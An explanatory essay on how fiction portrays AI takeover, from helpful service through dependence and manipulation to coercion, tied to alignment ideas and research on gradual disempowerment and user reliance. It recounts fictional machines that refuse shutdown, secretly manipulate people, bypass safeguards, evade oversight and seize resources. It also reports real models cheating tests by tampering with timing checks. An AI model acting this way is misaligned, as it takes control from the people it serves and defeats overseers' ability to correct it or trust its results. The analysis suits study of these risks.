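# Fiction about AI takeover: how stories take a helpful machine from service to coercion

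## What these stories are and the path they describe

In stories of AI takeover, artificial intelligence systems rather than people end up with decisive control over what happens to humanity. Many start with a product that works. In *A Friendly Face*, a 2023 short story, a company sells a personal assistant named Friendlyface, which writes messages, books flights and gives such good advice that one tester credits it with saving her marriage. Users, firms and finally the company's own staff come to rely on it for most decisions. A year after the launch, the directors treat its suggestions as orders, and people who resist find that the assistant controls their phones and bank accounts. Rumours spread that it will soon offer to upload human minds to a computer.

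The plot runs through five stages.

1. Useful service. A company or a government builds an AI system to help people with tasks: a household robot, an email assistant, the host of a game. Such a system is a service AI, and at this stage it does what its buyers hoped for.
2. Dependence and growing power. People hand over more tasks, and with the tasks go passwords, money and decisions. They lose the skill or the staff to do the work themselves, so switching the system off becomes expensive.
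3. Manipulation. The system gets people to choose something by bypassing or exploiting their judgement, without a threat.
4. Coercion. The system gets people to comply by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse.
5. A final state in which people no longer decide anything that matters. In many of the stories this is uploading, the transfer of human minds into a computer that the AI runs.

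The early stages supply the means for the later ones. An assistant that has read a man's mail for years knows enough to sway him, and a system that handles his payments can withhold them. The third stage, manipulation, becomes the fourth, coercion, when the machine makes a threat. An assistant that hides a better offer so that its user signs a contract is manipulating him, while one that threatens to freeze his account unless he signs is coercing him. Unlike a coerced person, who knows that something is wrong, a manipulated one may be delighted with the service, which helps explain why so few characters in these stories raise the alarm in time.

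Few works contain every stage. Some stop at dependence, others pass quickly over the useful product to get to the threats, and uploading is mostly a feature of the later ones. These are the works that matter most for the path, in order of appearance:

- 1909: E. M. Forster, "The Machine Stops"
- 1947: Jack Williamson, "With Folded Hands"
- 1950: Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"
- 1966: D. F. Jones, *Colossus*
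- 2011: William Hertling, *Avogadro Corp*
- 2012: Iceman (a pseudonym), *Friendship is Optimal*
- 2023: Karl von Wendt and colleagues, *A Friendly Face*
- 2025: Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027*

### The older plot, in which the servant rebels

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* traces the artificial servant to the *Iliad*, in which the smith god Hephaestus has golden attendants who serve him faithfully. The servant that turns on its maker became the standard story much later. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) set the pattern, and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. In the play, as *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) recounts, a Humanity League protests against the exploitation of the robots, and the robots then rise against their makers. The *Terminator* films and the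 television series *Westworld* retell the same story.

*R.U.R.* also begins with a product that customers are glad to have. A factory sells artificial workers, which Stoddard (2006) points out in *Perfect Servants* are living organisms, not machines. The two plots differ in why the servant becomes dangerous. Čapek's robots come to resent the masters who exploit them and want to be masters themselves, a purpose they were never sold to serve. In the service plot, the machine can become dangerous without being mistreated, holding a grudge or changing its goal. Stoddard draws the contrast through Williamson's humanoids, household robots whose eagerness to help and protect people is itself the threat.

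The two plots therefore call for different precautions. A maker who fears rebellion can treat the servants better, or build them without feelings. Neither step stops a machine that has no feelings and is carrying out its task. In that case the fault lies in the task, or in how much control people have given the machine.

*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), a review of the debate over machines far more intelligent than humans, reports that most essayists explicitly reject the rebellion plot of *Terminator*, in which a malevolent computer sends robots to hunt people down. They stress the danger of AI that is indifferent to people. That description fits only some of the machines in the service plot. Williamson's humanoids are nearly the opposite of indifferent, since everything they do is for somebody's good.

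The rebellion plot still comes to mind first. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, none of them in science or engineering programmes, and asked them to imagine a very bad future involving AI and robots. For many, the first image was *Terminator*. Roughly a third of the students used a well-known film as shorthand and left the interviewer to fill in the rest; one answered only "Like the Matrix!" One student described the other plot, a world in which robots do everything and people sit at home, useless, and named the film *WALL-E*. Most students did not offer these pictures as predictions, but they thought milder versions of the same problems could be real.

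### Four hopes and the fears that belong to them

A much-used map of this material comes from Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, who published *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* in 2019. Baker (2024), in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, describes its basis as a survey of 300 works, fictional and non-fictional. Cave and Dihal make their claim about English-language Western portrayals, so the map covers one tradition of storytelling and need not hold for, say, Japan. They found four hopes in it and paired each with a fear:

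- Ease, the wish to be free of drudgery, becomes obsolescence when nobody needs people's work.
- Gratification, the wish for pleasure and company on demand, becomes alienation when people prefer machines to each other.
- Immortality, the wish for a much longer and healthier life, becomes inhumanity when a person gives up their identity to get it.
- Dominance, the wish for power over enemies, becomes an uprising when people's own weapons turn on them.

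Cave and Dihal write, "The conditions required to fulfil each hope also make a dystopian future possible." The first three pairs of hope and fear follow the service plot closely. A machine that takes over all the tedious work needs access to everything the work involves, and the people it relieves fall out of practice, which is the stage of dependence. A machine that meets every desire must know those desires in detail, and a user who prefers its company has fewer friends to ask for a second opinion, which makes manipulation easier. Immortality turns into inhumanity most literally in uploading, which offers endless life but requires giving up the body. The fourth pair belongs mainly to the rebellion plot. *Colossus* is the exception in the list above, because its machine is a defence computer that uses against people the power they built it to hold.

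In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal tested whether the public also sees hope and fear as two sides of one thing. They surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom and weighted the answers to represent the population. The 85% who had heard of AI read eight short statements, one for each hope and each fear, in random order and with no sign of how they were paired. These respondents said which statements they had come across before and rated each from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). In the figures below, "concerned" means a rating of 1 to 3 and "excited" means 8 to 10.

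| Statement | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease (hope) | 53% | 13% | 29% |
| Obsolescence (fear) | 55% | 51% | 8% |
| Gratification (hope) | 16% | 30% | 11% |
| Alienation (fear) | 20% | 51% | 8% |
| Immortality (hope) | 19% | 21% | 25% |
| Inhumanity (fear) | 13% | 38% | 8% |
| Dominance (hope) | 30% | 34% | 17% |
| Uprising (fear) | 44% | 45% | 7% |

More of the British respondents had heard that AI might make humans unnecessary than had heard that computers might become more powerful than humans. This seems to conflict with the Budapest interviews, but the tasks differed. The British respondents picked familiar ideas from a list, while the students had to think of a catastrophe unaided, and films about killer robots gave them examples to draw on.

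The most revealing result is for gratification, where nearly three times as many people felt concerned as excited. The statement described AI as a perfect friend, always there to listen and ready to meet every desire, and contained nothing negative. Cave and colleagues infer that respondents looked past the friendly wording and reacted to the idea of machines replacing human company. General dislike of AI cannot fully explain the result, since the ease statement drew more excitement than concern. But some of the gap may come from the wording, because the ease statement described only computers taking on more tasks, while the gratification statement described perfection. The obsolescence statement also overlapped with the alienation statement, as Cave and colleagues concede, because it mentioned relationships and socialising as well as jobs.

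On most accounts, the difference between a hope and its matching fear is control. The machine may do exactly the same things in both versions, but in the hopeful one people can still tell it to stop. Baker treats control as the idea that links each hope to its fear. An analysis of over 100,000 film subtitles, presented at the first of the workshops behind the Royal Society document, found that control, or the loss of it, kept recurring in films about AI.

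### Takeover, alignment and uploading

An AI takeover is the loss of that control on the largest scale, an outcome in which AI systems rather than people hold decisive control over what happens to humanity. It requires no robots or violence, and it can leave every human office in place, as in the Friendlyface story, where the directors keep their seats. It counts as a takeover if people who wanted to change course no longer could. A dictator who seizes a country with the help of obedient AI systems has not brought about an AI takeover in this sense, because a person still decides.

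Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers and users want. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, describe it as aligning the values of an AI with those of humans. Alignment is separate from capability, so a very capable system can be badly aligned. Alignment can fail in two ways. The makers may misspecify the objective, stating a goal that leaves out something people care about, so that pursuing it fully does harm. Williamson's humanoids are the classic case. The makers may also know what they want and still produce a system that pursues something else. The safety team in *A Friendly Face* fears this second failure and cannot rule it out.

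Uploading means copying or moving a person's mind into a computer. The idea assumes that a mind is a pattern of brain activity, so a computer that reproduced the pattern closely enough would have the same mind. Nobody can do this with a human brain, and philosophers dispute whether the result would be the same person or only a copy with the same memories. In most of these stories the procedure destroys the brain, so the decision is final. The uploaded person then lives on hardware that the AI operates, with no body to return to.

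### How a present-day language model gets its behaviour

In most of the older stories, somebody typed in the machine's goal. Asimov's robots run on three numbered laws, and Williamson's humanoids run on a single sentence. A language model, the kind of system behind today's chat assistants, contains no such line. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers or more, which developers set by training the model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next word in a very large body of text, fiction included (strictly, each next token, which may be only part of a word). After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly so that the words that really came next would have received a higher probability. After trillions of words, the model can continue almost any text, such as a doctor's letter or a villain's speech, but it has no settled habit of being helpful.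 Developers build that habit in post-training. They train the model on sample conversations in which an assistant answers well, then have it produce many answers, score them, and strengthen the tendencies behind the high-scoring ones, a method known as reinforcement learning. The scores may come from people who compare two answers, from a second model that applies written principles, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Companies also type instructions to the model before a conversation begins, but how far it follows them depends on its training. Developers choose what to reward, but they have to test the model to find out what they have made. Friendlyface's makers are in the same position. They reward decisions that three AI judges approve as lawful, healthy and welcome to the user, but they cannot tell from its good conduct in every test what goal it has ended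 up with.

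## Orders to serve and protect, carried out literally

The machines in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" have their goal written on a plate on their chests, and they follow it faithfully to the end. The story appeared in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, then the leading American science fiction magazine, and Sam Moskowitz later included it in the anthology *Doorway Into Time*.

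### What the humanoids do

Underhill sells household androids, big clumsy machines, in a small town called Two Rivers. One afternoon he finds a shop that was not there the week before, selling humanoids, slim black machines that act as their own salesmen. Their plates read "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm", which they call the Prime Directive. The Central, a great computer on the planet Wing IV, controls all of them.

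Any household can try a humanoid for free, but to get the full service the customer must sign over everything he owns. When a humanoid brings Underhill the form, he says he would rather run his own business and take care of himself. It replies the Prime Directive makes this impossible, since people no longer need to care for themselves. Nobody forces him to sign, but people who have seen a humanoid don't want the androids he sells, and the bank won't lend to a firm with such a competitor. Humanoids soon sit at the bank's desks and assist the town's judges and lawyers, and Underhill loses his business within days.

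Underhill's wife, Aurora, has meanwhile accepted the trial. On its first day the humanoid cleans the house, gives their daughter Gay a music lesson, does Aurora's hair and serves the most elaborate dinner Underhill can remember. He asks Aurora to send it away but gives in as soon as he sees her tears.

The humanoids then begin banning things, and they give a reason for each ban. Aurora may not cook, because knives are sharp and stoves are hot. She may not drive or sew. The humanoids remove her novels, which deal with unhappy people in dangerous situations, and her sweets, because being even slightly overweight shortens life. Her son Frank loses his football, his pocketknife and his skates, and when he runs away a humanoid brings him back. Underhill cannot open a door or turn on a tap in his own house. When he asks sourly about wooden blocks for the children, a humanoid explains that wood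 is dangerously hard and offers plastic ones. The humanoids don't ban Gay's violin, but she gives it up because her new teachers play so much better than she ever will that she sees no use in practising.

Aurora's lodger, a sick old man named Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. His physics research had supplied the weapon for a war that destroyed most life on Wing IV. Out of guilt, he set out to build machines that nobody could use for war or crime, and he designed the Central to resist all human tampering. He was proud of the result until a stranger broke into his office and tried to shoot him. The humanoids took the man away to an operating room. When Sledge next saw him, the man was grinning in bed. He had no memory of the attack and whispered that he liked the humanoids. The humanoids told Sledge that many people had needed brain surgery, drugs or hypnosis before they could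 be happy under the Prime Directive.

Sledge then toured the planet and found its people idle. The humanoids had declared most active sports too dangerous and had forbidden science, because a laboratory can produce dangerous things. He went back to change the directive so that people could risk their lives if they chose. The humanoids overpowered him and put him on a ship. He has been on the run ever since, and three attempts to attack the Central have failed.

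Sledge is building a last weapon in Underhill's garage, a beam that should set off nuclear fusion in the seas of Wing IV, 109 light-years away. Underhill makes parts for it with tools the two men save from his basement just before the humanoids can throw the tools away. They fire the beam, and it fails. The humanoids operate on Sledge, who wakes up content. They blame his long rebellion on a brain tumour, a detail also found in the plot summary in Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*. Underhill understands that they will operate on him too if he seems unhappy, so he tells the humanoid driving him home that everything is wonderful. Then he folds his hands, because there is nothing left for him to do.

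In an interview with the critic Larry McCaffery, published in 1991, Williamson said he wrote the story just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made people wonder whether inventions made with the best intentions might end in disaster. Its immediate source was a fragment he had abandoned, about an astronaut whose robot companion was physically superior in every way. He connected the feeling of the story with his early childhood on an isolated ranch only much later. Adults who loved him had protected him from so many dangers there that he felt trapped, but he could not hate them for it. Stoddard also reads the story politically, comparing the humanoids, which absorb every private business in town, to the state in a socialist planned economy. He points out that Williamson's sequel, the novel *The Humanoids*, seems to end by approving of the machines, and that readers cannot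 be sure whether the approval is ironic.

### Why the humanoids ban everything

Sledge misspecified the objective by asking for protection from harm and leaving out all the things people willingly take risks for. A small example with invented figures shows why the bans have no natural stopping point.

Suppose an overseer looks after one person who has four pastimes. A year of each pastime is worth some number of points to that person and carries some risk of injury. The last column is the value minus 400 times the risk, assuming that an injury takes away 400 points.

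| Activity | Value | Risk of injury | Value left after risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 30 | 2% | 30 − 8 = 22 |
| Woodwork | 20 | 4% | 20 − 16 = 4 |
| Driving in the country | 12 | 4% | 12 − 16 = −4 |
| Football | 20 | 10% | 20 − 40 = −20 |

The first overseer's only instruction is to make the total risk as small as possible. If it allows all four activities, it should expect 0.20 injuries a year. Banning football lowers the figure to 0.10, banning driving as well lowers it to 0.06, and banning woodwork too lowers it to 0.02. Only banning cooking as well brings it to zero, so the overseer bans all four. It ignores the value column, so it would ban cooking whether cooking was worth 30 points or 30 million. It also bans wooden blocks and sweets, because their risk is small but not zero.

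An overseer that weighs value against risk allows an activity whenever the last column is positive. Here it permits cooking and woodwork and bans driving and football. This result depends on deducting 400 points for an injury. If the deduction is 100 points, the overseer allows all four activities. At 1,000 points it allows only cooking, and at 2,000 it bans all four, as does the overseer that considers only risk.

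Accident records could supply the risk column, but the four values and a figure for how bad an injury is would have to come from somewhere other than the Prime Directive. Sledge would have needed a separate set of values for each person, since Underhill loves working with tools and Aurora would rather sew. He would also have needed different figures for a cut finger, a broken leg and a death.

A machine might estimate the missing numbers by watching what people do. Someone who knows the danger and plays football anyway shows that the game is worth more to him than the risk. The method fails when people misjudge the danger, which is a fair argument for some protection. It also fails once the bans begin, because people can no longer show how much they value an activity by choosing it. Sledge's amendment would have avoided the problem by leaving the choice to each person, who could use his own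 numbers without telling anyone what they were.

Adding happiness to the directive would not be enough either. The humanoids already say they exist to increase people's happiness as well as their safety, and they take this to include surgery. A machine that can operate on its owner's brain can make the owner value sitting still to any degree. The value column would have to record what people cared about before the machine altered them. Even that would miss what happened to Gay, who lost the violin without anyone taking it from her, because it was worth less to her once a machine could play it better.

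### A service that refuses nothing

A year earlier, Murray Leinster had published almost the opposite story, *A Logic Named Joe* (1946), in the same magazine. It appeared under his real name, Will F. Jenkins, according to a note in the 2005 collection of his work. In the story, every household has a "logic", a screen with a keyboard connected to a building full of recorded facts and broadcasts. People use their logics to make calls, look up share prices and do the children's homework. Censor circuits block questions whose answers the public should not have.

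A tiny fault on the assembly line gives one logic, Joe, a will of its own. "Joe ain't vicious," says the narrator, a repairman. Joe wants to work properly and decides logics could do much more for people than anyone has asked of them. He bypasses the censor circuits because they get in the way of good service. Then every screen in town begins to offer help with anything its user wants to do but doesn't know how to.

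Some of the logic's advice is useful. It tells a drunk who wants to hide his drinking from his wife how to sober up in minutes, and he makes a fortune from the recipe. But when a repairman asks, as a joke, how to get rid of his wife, the logic asks whether she is blonde or brunette and gives him an undetectable poison matched to her hair colour. It gives a fourteen-year-old boy plans for a counterfeiting machine. Over the next twenty-four hours there are 54 more robberies than usual, all expertly planned. Anyone who types in a neighbour's name can read her age, her debts and her husband's arrests.

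Joe's idea of service leaves out guarding people from harm, which is central to the humanoids' directive. He considers how useful an answer is to the person asking but ignores the harm it does, mostly to others, such as the wife or the bank. Unlike Sledge, Leinster's engineers foresaw the danger and installed a safeguard, but they made it a filter on the answers rather than part of the machine's purpose. Joe cares only about answering, so he treats the filter as another fault to repair.

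A Computer History Museum essay on the story connects it with people's dependence on their tools and the fear of losing control to them. Leinster combines these themes when the technicians who run the central store refuse to shut it down because every business relies on it and nobody remembers how to manage without it. The repairman ends the crisis by finding Joe and switching him off, which he can do because Joe, though ambitious, has never prepared for anyone to interfere with him. The repairman then keeps Joe in his cellar, and is still tempted to turn him on and ask how to make a couple of million dollars.

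### Why "obey" gives no protection

The humanoids cannot be switched off so easily, although their directive tells them to obey. The sentence itself does not rank obedience against protection, but they always put protection first. Isaac Asimov wrote the same ranking into his Three Laws of Robotics, which Stoddard sets beside Williamson's directive:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm.
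2. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. It must protect its own existence, as long as this does not conflict with the other two.

Under such a ranking, a machine obeys an order only if doing so would let nobody come to harm. It would obey an order to lay the table. But if Underhill ordered the humanoids to stop work and leave the planet, they would refuse, because without them people would return to their stoves, their cars and eventually their wars, and some would get hurt. A machine has the same reason to refuse any order to stop, whoever gives it, as long as it is preventing some harm, and the reason gets stronger the more harm it prevents.

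Sledge had even built in an exception for himself. The humanoids were not to touch him, enter the place where he was or restrict his freedom unless he asked. They respected this for years, but ignored it when he tried to reach the relays that held the directive. They also guard themselves, although the directive does not mention it. As Stoddard observes, a humanoid that did not survive could not serve, obey or guard anyone. Their rule against violence also has an exception. "We cannot injure any human being," one of them tells Underhill, "unless to prevent greater injury to another."

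The humanoids do all this without misunderstanding anyone. They know what Sledge wants when he walks into the tower, and they stop him because of it. Understanding what people mean therefore does not set language models apart from these machines, and it does not settle whether a machine will act on what it understands.

Sledge knew the danger of putting obedience first. Politicians and soldiers had wanted his machines without restrictions so that they could loot other planets, and a machine that obeys above all else will fight for whoever commands it. Ranking protection first prevented that misuse, but it also kept anyone from correcting his mistakes later. He could have made a narrower exception, under which a humanoid refuses orders to do harm but always stops when told to. Sledge trusted people too little to accept this, since any burglar could then have stopped a humanoid with a word.

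In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*, Asimov applies his laws to the economy of the whole world. Four computers called the Machines plan production for the Earth's four regions. The World Coordinator investigates small errors in their work and finds that the errors hurt executives connected with the Society for Humanity, a group that wants people to make their own economic decisions again. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the errors are deliberate. In her account, the Machines protect humanity as a whole, and humanity would suffer without them, so they take away their opponents' influence by making them lose posts or money, and do no more harm than necessary.

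Unlike the humanoids, the Machines weigh harms against benefits, and they accept a small harm to a few people for a larger benefit to everyone. They must therefore assign some value to an executive's career relative to the general good, but they chose that value themselves and no human can inspect it. They also work in secret, whereas the humanoids announce every ban and give the reason, so Underhill at least knows what he is fighting. The people in Asimov's story keep their offices and go on making decisions, and most of them never learn that the Machines have arranged the outcome. Calvin is not troubled by this, and Stoddard reads Asimov as sharing her approval. It still meets the definition of an AI takeover, because people who want to change course no longer can. Roger Williams later gave far greater powers to another machine bound by protective laws in his novel *The Metamorphosis of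 Prime Intellect*.

### Pursuing a score

Tests of real AI systems have found behaviour related to the humanoids' literalness. METR, an organisation that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, has caught language models cheating in its tests by passing the check at the end of a task without doing the work the task was meant to require. A model asked to speed up a program might, for example, tamper with the clock that times it. Cheating makes a model's ability harder to measure, because counting such an attempt as a success raises the estimate and counting it as a failure lowers it.

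In both cases, people wrote down less than they wanted, and a machine met the written requirement. Sledge's error was in the goal itself. He asked for people to be safe from injury, and the humanoids keep them safe without cheating. METR's testers wanted a finished task but used a check as a stand-in for it, so a model could cheat by passing the check and leaving the task undone. Cheating alone is not enough to tell whether a model has a lasting aim of getting high scores or has picked up a habit that appears in tests like these.

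If Sledge had rewarded his machines for recording few injuries, they could have let Aurora keep using her kitchen and stopped recording her burns. Requiring accurate records would have prevented this, but it would not have changed the humanoids in Williamson's story, which would have taken away her knives even while keeping accurate records.

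## How the helper gains power: what people hand over and what it takes

Williamson's humanoids gain power because their service is so good that customers let them into kitchens and banks, and because they use force to keep control of their own instructions.

In most takeover stories, people hand the machine some of its power and the machine takes the rest. People can hand power to a machine that has no aims, as a bank does when it leaves lending decisions to a credit score, but a machine takes power only if power helps it achieve an aim.

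### The machine nobody can do without

E. M. Forster published "The Machine Stops" in 1909 and later called it a reaction to one of the earlier heavens of H. G. Wells. Nearly everyone in the story lives alone in a six-sided underground room. Vashti, a lecturer on the history of music, presses buttons to get food, clothes, hot baths and literature from a worldwide system called the Machine. She knows several thousand people through it but almost never meets them. When her son Kuno asks her to visit him in person, she crosses the world by airship and hates the whole journey.

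Kuno tells her that he has been to the surface without a permit. People in his world have lost the strength to walk far, so he trained by walking up and down outside his room. The authorities now threaten him with Homelessness, which means putting him out on the surface, where the air is expected to kill him.

People built the Machine for comfort and gave up whatever it made unnecessary, though it never demanded this. They lost their strength, then their interest in seeing things at first hand, and finally their knowledge of how the Machine works. Each engineer understands only one part of it. A Central Committee abolishes the respirators people need to visit the surface and brings back religion, now as worship of the Machine. According to Forster's narrator, the Committee only announced changes that people already wanted.

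Then small things go wrong. Gasping sounds spoil Vashti's music, the artificial fruit goes mouldy and the bath water smells. She complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to forward her complaint, and she eventually gets used to the noises. When the beds stop appearing, people learn that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending, and nobody can do it. The lights and the air fail, and Vashti and Kuno die with everyone around them. Kuno has seen people living on the surface, so humanity will go on without the Machine.

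Kuno says of the Machine that it "proceeds—but not to our goal". It has no goal of its own either, so the story is a borderline case of AI takeover, in which people have lost control of their world without any artificial mind gaining it. The story shows how complete dependence could become without anyone plotting it. Forster is less convincing on why nobody turns back while it is still easy. He attributes this to habit, and later reverence, but a reader may doubt that a whole planet would be so passive.

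### Economy, culture and state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a more recent argument, based on competition instead of habit. It observes that economies, cultures and states serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also cannot run without people, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably healthy and willing to take part. If AI does the work more cheaply, these systems no longer need people, and people's deliberate steering weakens too.

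In the economy, firms need workers, so they pay wages, and people spend the wages on what they want. An example from the online debate about the paper shows why a well-meaning firm might not be able to keep employing people. Two firms each spend $10,000 a month. One employs a person for $5,000 and runs five AI workers with the rest, while its rival runs ten AI workers. If an AI worker gets as much done as a person, the rival gets the work of ten people for the same money that buys the first firm the work of six. The rival can cut its prices, investors prefer it, and the firm that kept its human employee goes out of business. This can happen even if every AI worker obeys its owner perfectly. As wages shrink, ordinary buyers influence a smaller share of what the economy produces.

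When machines take over the work, culture loses a restraint that people seldom notice. *Gradual Disempowerment* observes that a culture has always had to keep its members productive, and therefore alive, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers this one of the paper's best points. A belief that stopped everyone from farming would have died out with its believers. Once machines do the farming, such a belief can spread without the society collapsing. AI systems would also produce much of the material that competes for people's attention, and the material that holds attention best may not be good for them.

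States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator had to worry that the army might refuse to shoot. A government that taxes AI companies and uses AI to do the work of officials and police has much less to fear from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens' goodwill.

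Finally, the three systems are linked. When one fails people today, they can turn to another. Workers whom the economy treats badly, for example, can vote for a government that will protect them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken all three systems at once, and each to weaken the others. Rich companies influence politics and the media, and a public that has grown used to AI management does not vote against it. A government competing with others hesitates to slow down its own AI companies. People would gradually and permanently lose influence, without any machine trying to seize power.

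### Whether loyal assistants would prevent it

The main criticism is that people with obedient AI systems would notice and object. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic points out that shareholders already profit from companies whose work they barely understand. If AI systems ran those companies honestly, the profits would still go to human owners, who could spend them as they liked. The critic also asks why, if a government built gold statues for AI gods while voters starved, a politician couldn't win an election by promising to stop. On this view, power is more likely to end up with a few people, such as shareholders, dictators or corrupt officials. That could be a disaster for everyone else, but it would not be an AI takeover, because people would still be making the decisions.

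A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an essay about the paper, similarly argues that corrigibility, in a strong enough sense, would solve this problem. An AI system is corrigible if people can correct it or switch it off.

Defenders of the paper reply that obedience is not enough when rivals compete. One describes two teams, each with an AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B gives the same order but adds that the people must stay in charge. If only the stronger team survives, it will be team A, and its people will no longer be in charge.

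A critic answers that team B's condition puts it at very little disadvantage. Its AI can compete just as hard while leaving people the final decisions about how to use the winnings. Feeding everyone on Earth takes only about 1% of world output today, and the share would fall if AI made the world much richer. The critic sees the real disadvantage as a single delay to make sure the AI is loyal. Suppose team B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind team A to three months ahead. Without a delay, it wins half the time. If it spends one month on alignment, it wins only if it started more than a month ahead, a 2 in 6 chance. If the alignment work succeeds half the time, team B wins and stays in control in 1 case out of 6. Those are poor odds, but the danger in this example is an ordinary alignment failure rather than a slow drift.

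The dispute therefore depends on whether human control weakens a team once or continually. Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping people in charge reduces team B's strength relative to team A by 2%. If this happens once, team B permanently keeps 98% of its relative strength. If it happens every month, team B has about 30% left after five years. People who must read and approve decisions weaken their team continually, but people who only receive the profits and can replace the management may not.

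Another reply is that people may not want what would keep them in control. An assistant that serves a person's present wishes will not make them think about the future if they prefer not to. Vashti, who finds Kuno's warnings distasteful, would ask her assistant to block his calls. An assistant could push her to think harder, but then its developers would be deciding how wise she ought to be.

Kulveit complains in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* that critics often count on one system to solve the problems of another. For example, someone who worries about the economy may trust the state to fix it, although AI is weakening the state in the same way. The complaint is fair against anyone who looks at one system at a time, but it doesn't explain how shareholders would lose their wealth or their control over it, as they would have to at some point. The critic asked for a story,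 even a caricature, in which each step towards that outcome is plausible, and could not think of one.

One of the paper's authors agreed with much of this criticism. The critic had assumed, among other things, that AI systems would not lie flagrantly, that no global war would break out, and that AI systems would have no rights of their own. The author expected the last assumption to fail first. The author was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it makes an outright takeover more likely. A system that already runs the factories and the police has less left to take, so this claim is easier to defend than the full argument.

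Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, draws on sociology to object to the account by Kulveit and colleagues. They describe feedback that makes each problem worse but none that slows it down, so their society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. But people also react to what they expect. When customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and bring it down, even if it was sound. Jedlička argues that fear of what AI might do could similarly cause major conflict long before AI can do it. People might also resist in time, though Jedlička claims only that steady decline is not the only possible future.

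### Dependence in real conversations

Researchers have looked for signs of disempowerment in individual users, though nobody can yet measure it across a whole society. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when the study came out, and two of their co-authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect users' privacy, a small language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest on scales from "none" to "severe".

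The scales mostly measure potential for harm, because a conversation seldom shows what the user did next. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, and for ones in which users handed the assistant their moral judgements or personal decisions. Severe cases of each occurred in 1 to 10 of every 10,000 conversations. False beliefs were the most common, at 0.076%, which would be about 76,000 conversations a day for an assistant that had 100 million.

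At the severe end of the reliance scale, people could not get through the day without the assistant, and some asked it whether to shower or eat first. Severe reliance appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations, but it was rarer than severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, which appeared in about 1 in 300. Roughly a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance came from people whose other sources of support had collapsed, and many of them seem to have turned to the assistant because they had little else.

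In one group of conversations, users handed their romantic messages over to the assistant, which wrote them word for word over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending the next one. Users mostly sent what it wrote and came back for more. Evidence that someone had acted against their own values, usually an expression of regret, appeared in 0.018% of all conversations. The true figure is probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never tell the assistant.

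About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms. A company that trained its assistant only to please people in the moment could therefore unintentionally encourage dependence.

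Sharma and colleagues also graded over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that disempowerment potential rose over the period. They could not tell why. The assistant may have changed, people may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

The study covers one company's assistant, and the main sample covers one week. The grading model usually came within one level of human graders, a loose standard on a four-level scale. More importantly for the question of dependence, the researchers assessed each conversation separately. A person who consults the assistant about every decision for a year, one short question at a time, could look independent in each conversation. The study also does not count every lost skill as disempowerment. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite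 navigation can still go where he wants. By that standard, Vashti's weak legs matter less than her inability to judge whether the Machine is failing.

### A task that gives reasons to seek power

People depended on the assistant in these conversations whether or not it wanted anything. William Hertling's novel *Avogadro Corp* (2011) begins with an equally modest product, the Email Language Optimization Program (ELOPe), which suggests wording that makes an email's recipient more likely to agree. ELOPe needs so many servers that its designer, David Ryan, fears the company will cancel it, so he secretly instructs it to secure the success of its own project.

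The project soon receives extra servers and programmers, which delights Ryan's team. ELOPe then redirects company money, moves employees to other posts and arms itself. It evades the company's oversight long enough to become very hard to remove, and survives the attempt to shut it down.

Ryan more or less told ELOPe to stay in existence, since a cancelled project cannot succeed. He didn't mention money, staff or weapons, but ELOPe acquires them because they make cancellation less likely. A program with a different long-term goal could have used them too. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals generally give an agent the same reasons to keep running and gather resources.

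In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro gave the example of a robot built to play chess. The robot can't win games while it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. More computers would improve its play, so it has a reason to acquire them. Omohundro argued that unless its designers took special care, the robot would do both without regard for anyone's safety, even though its only goal was to play good chess.

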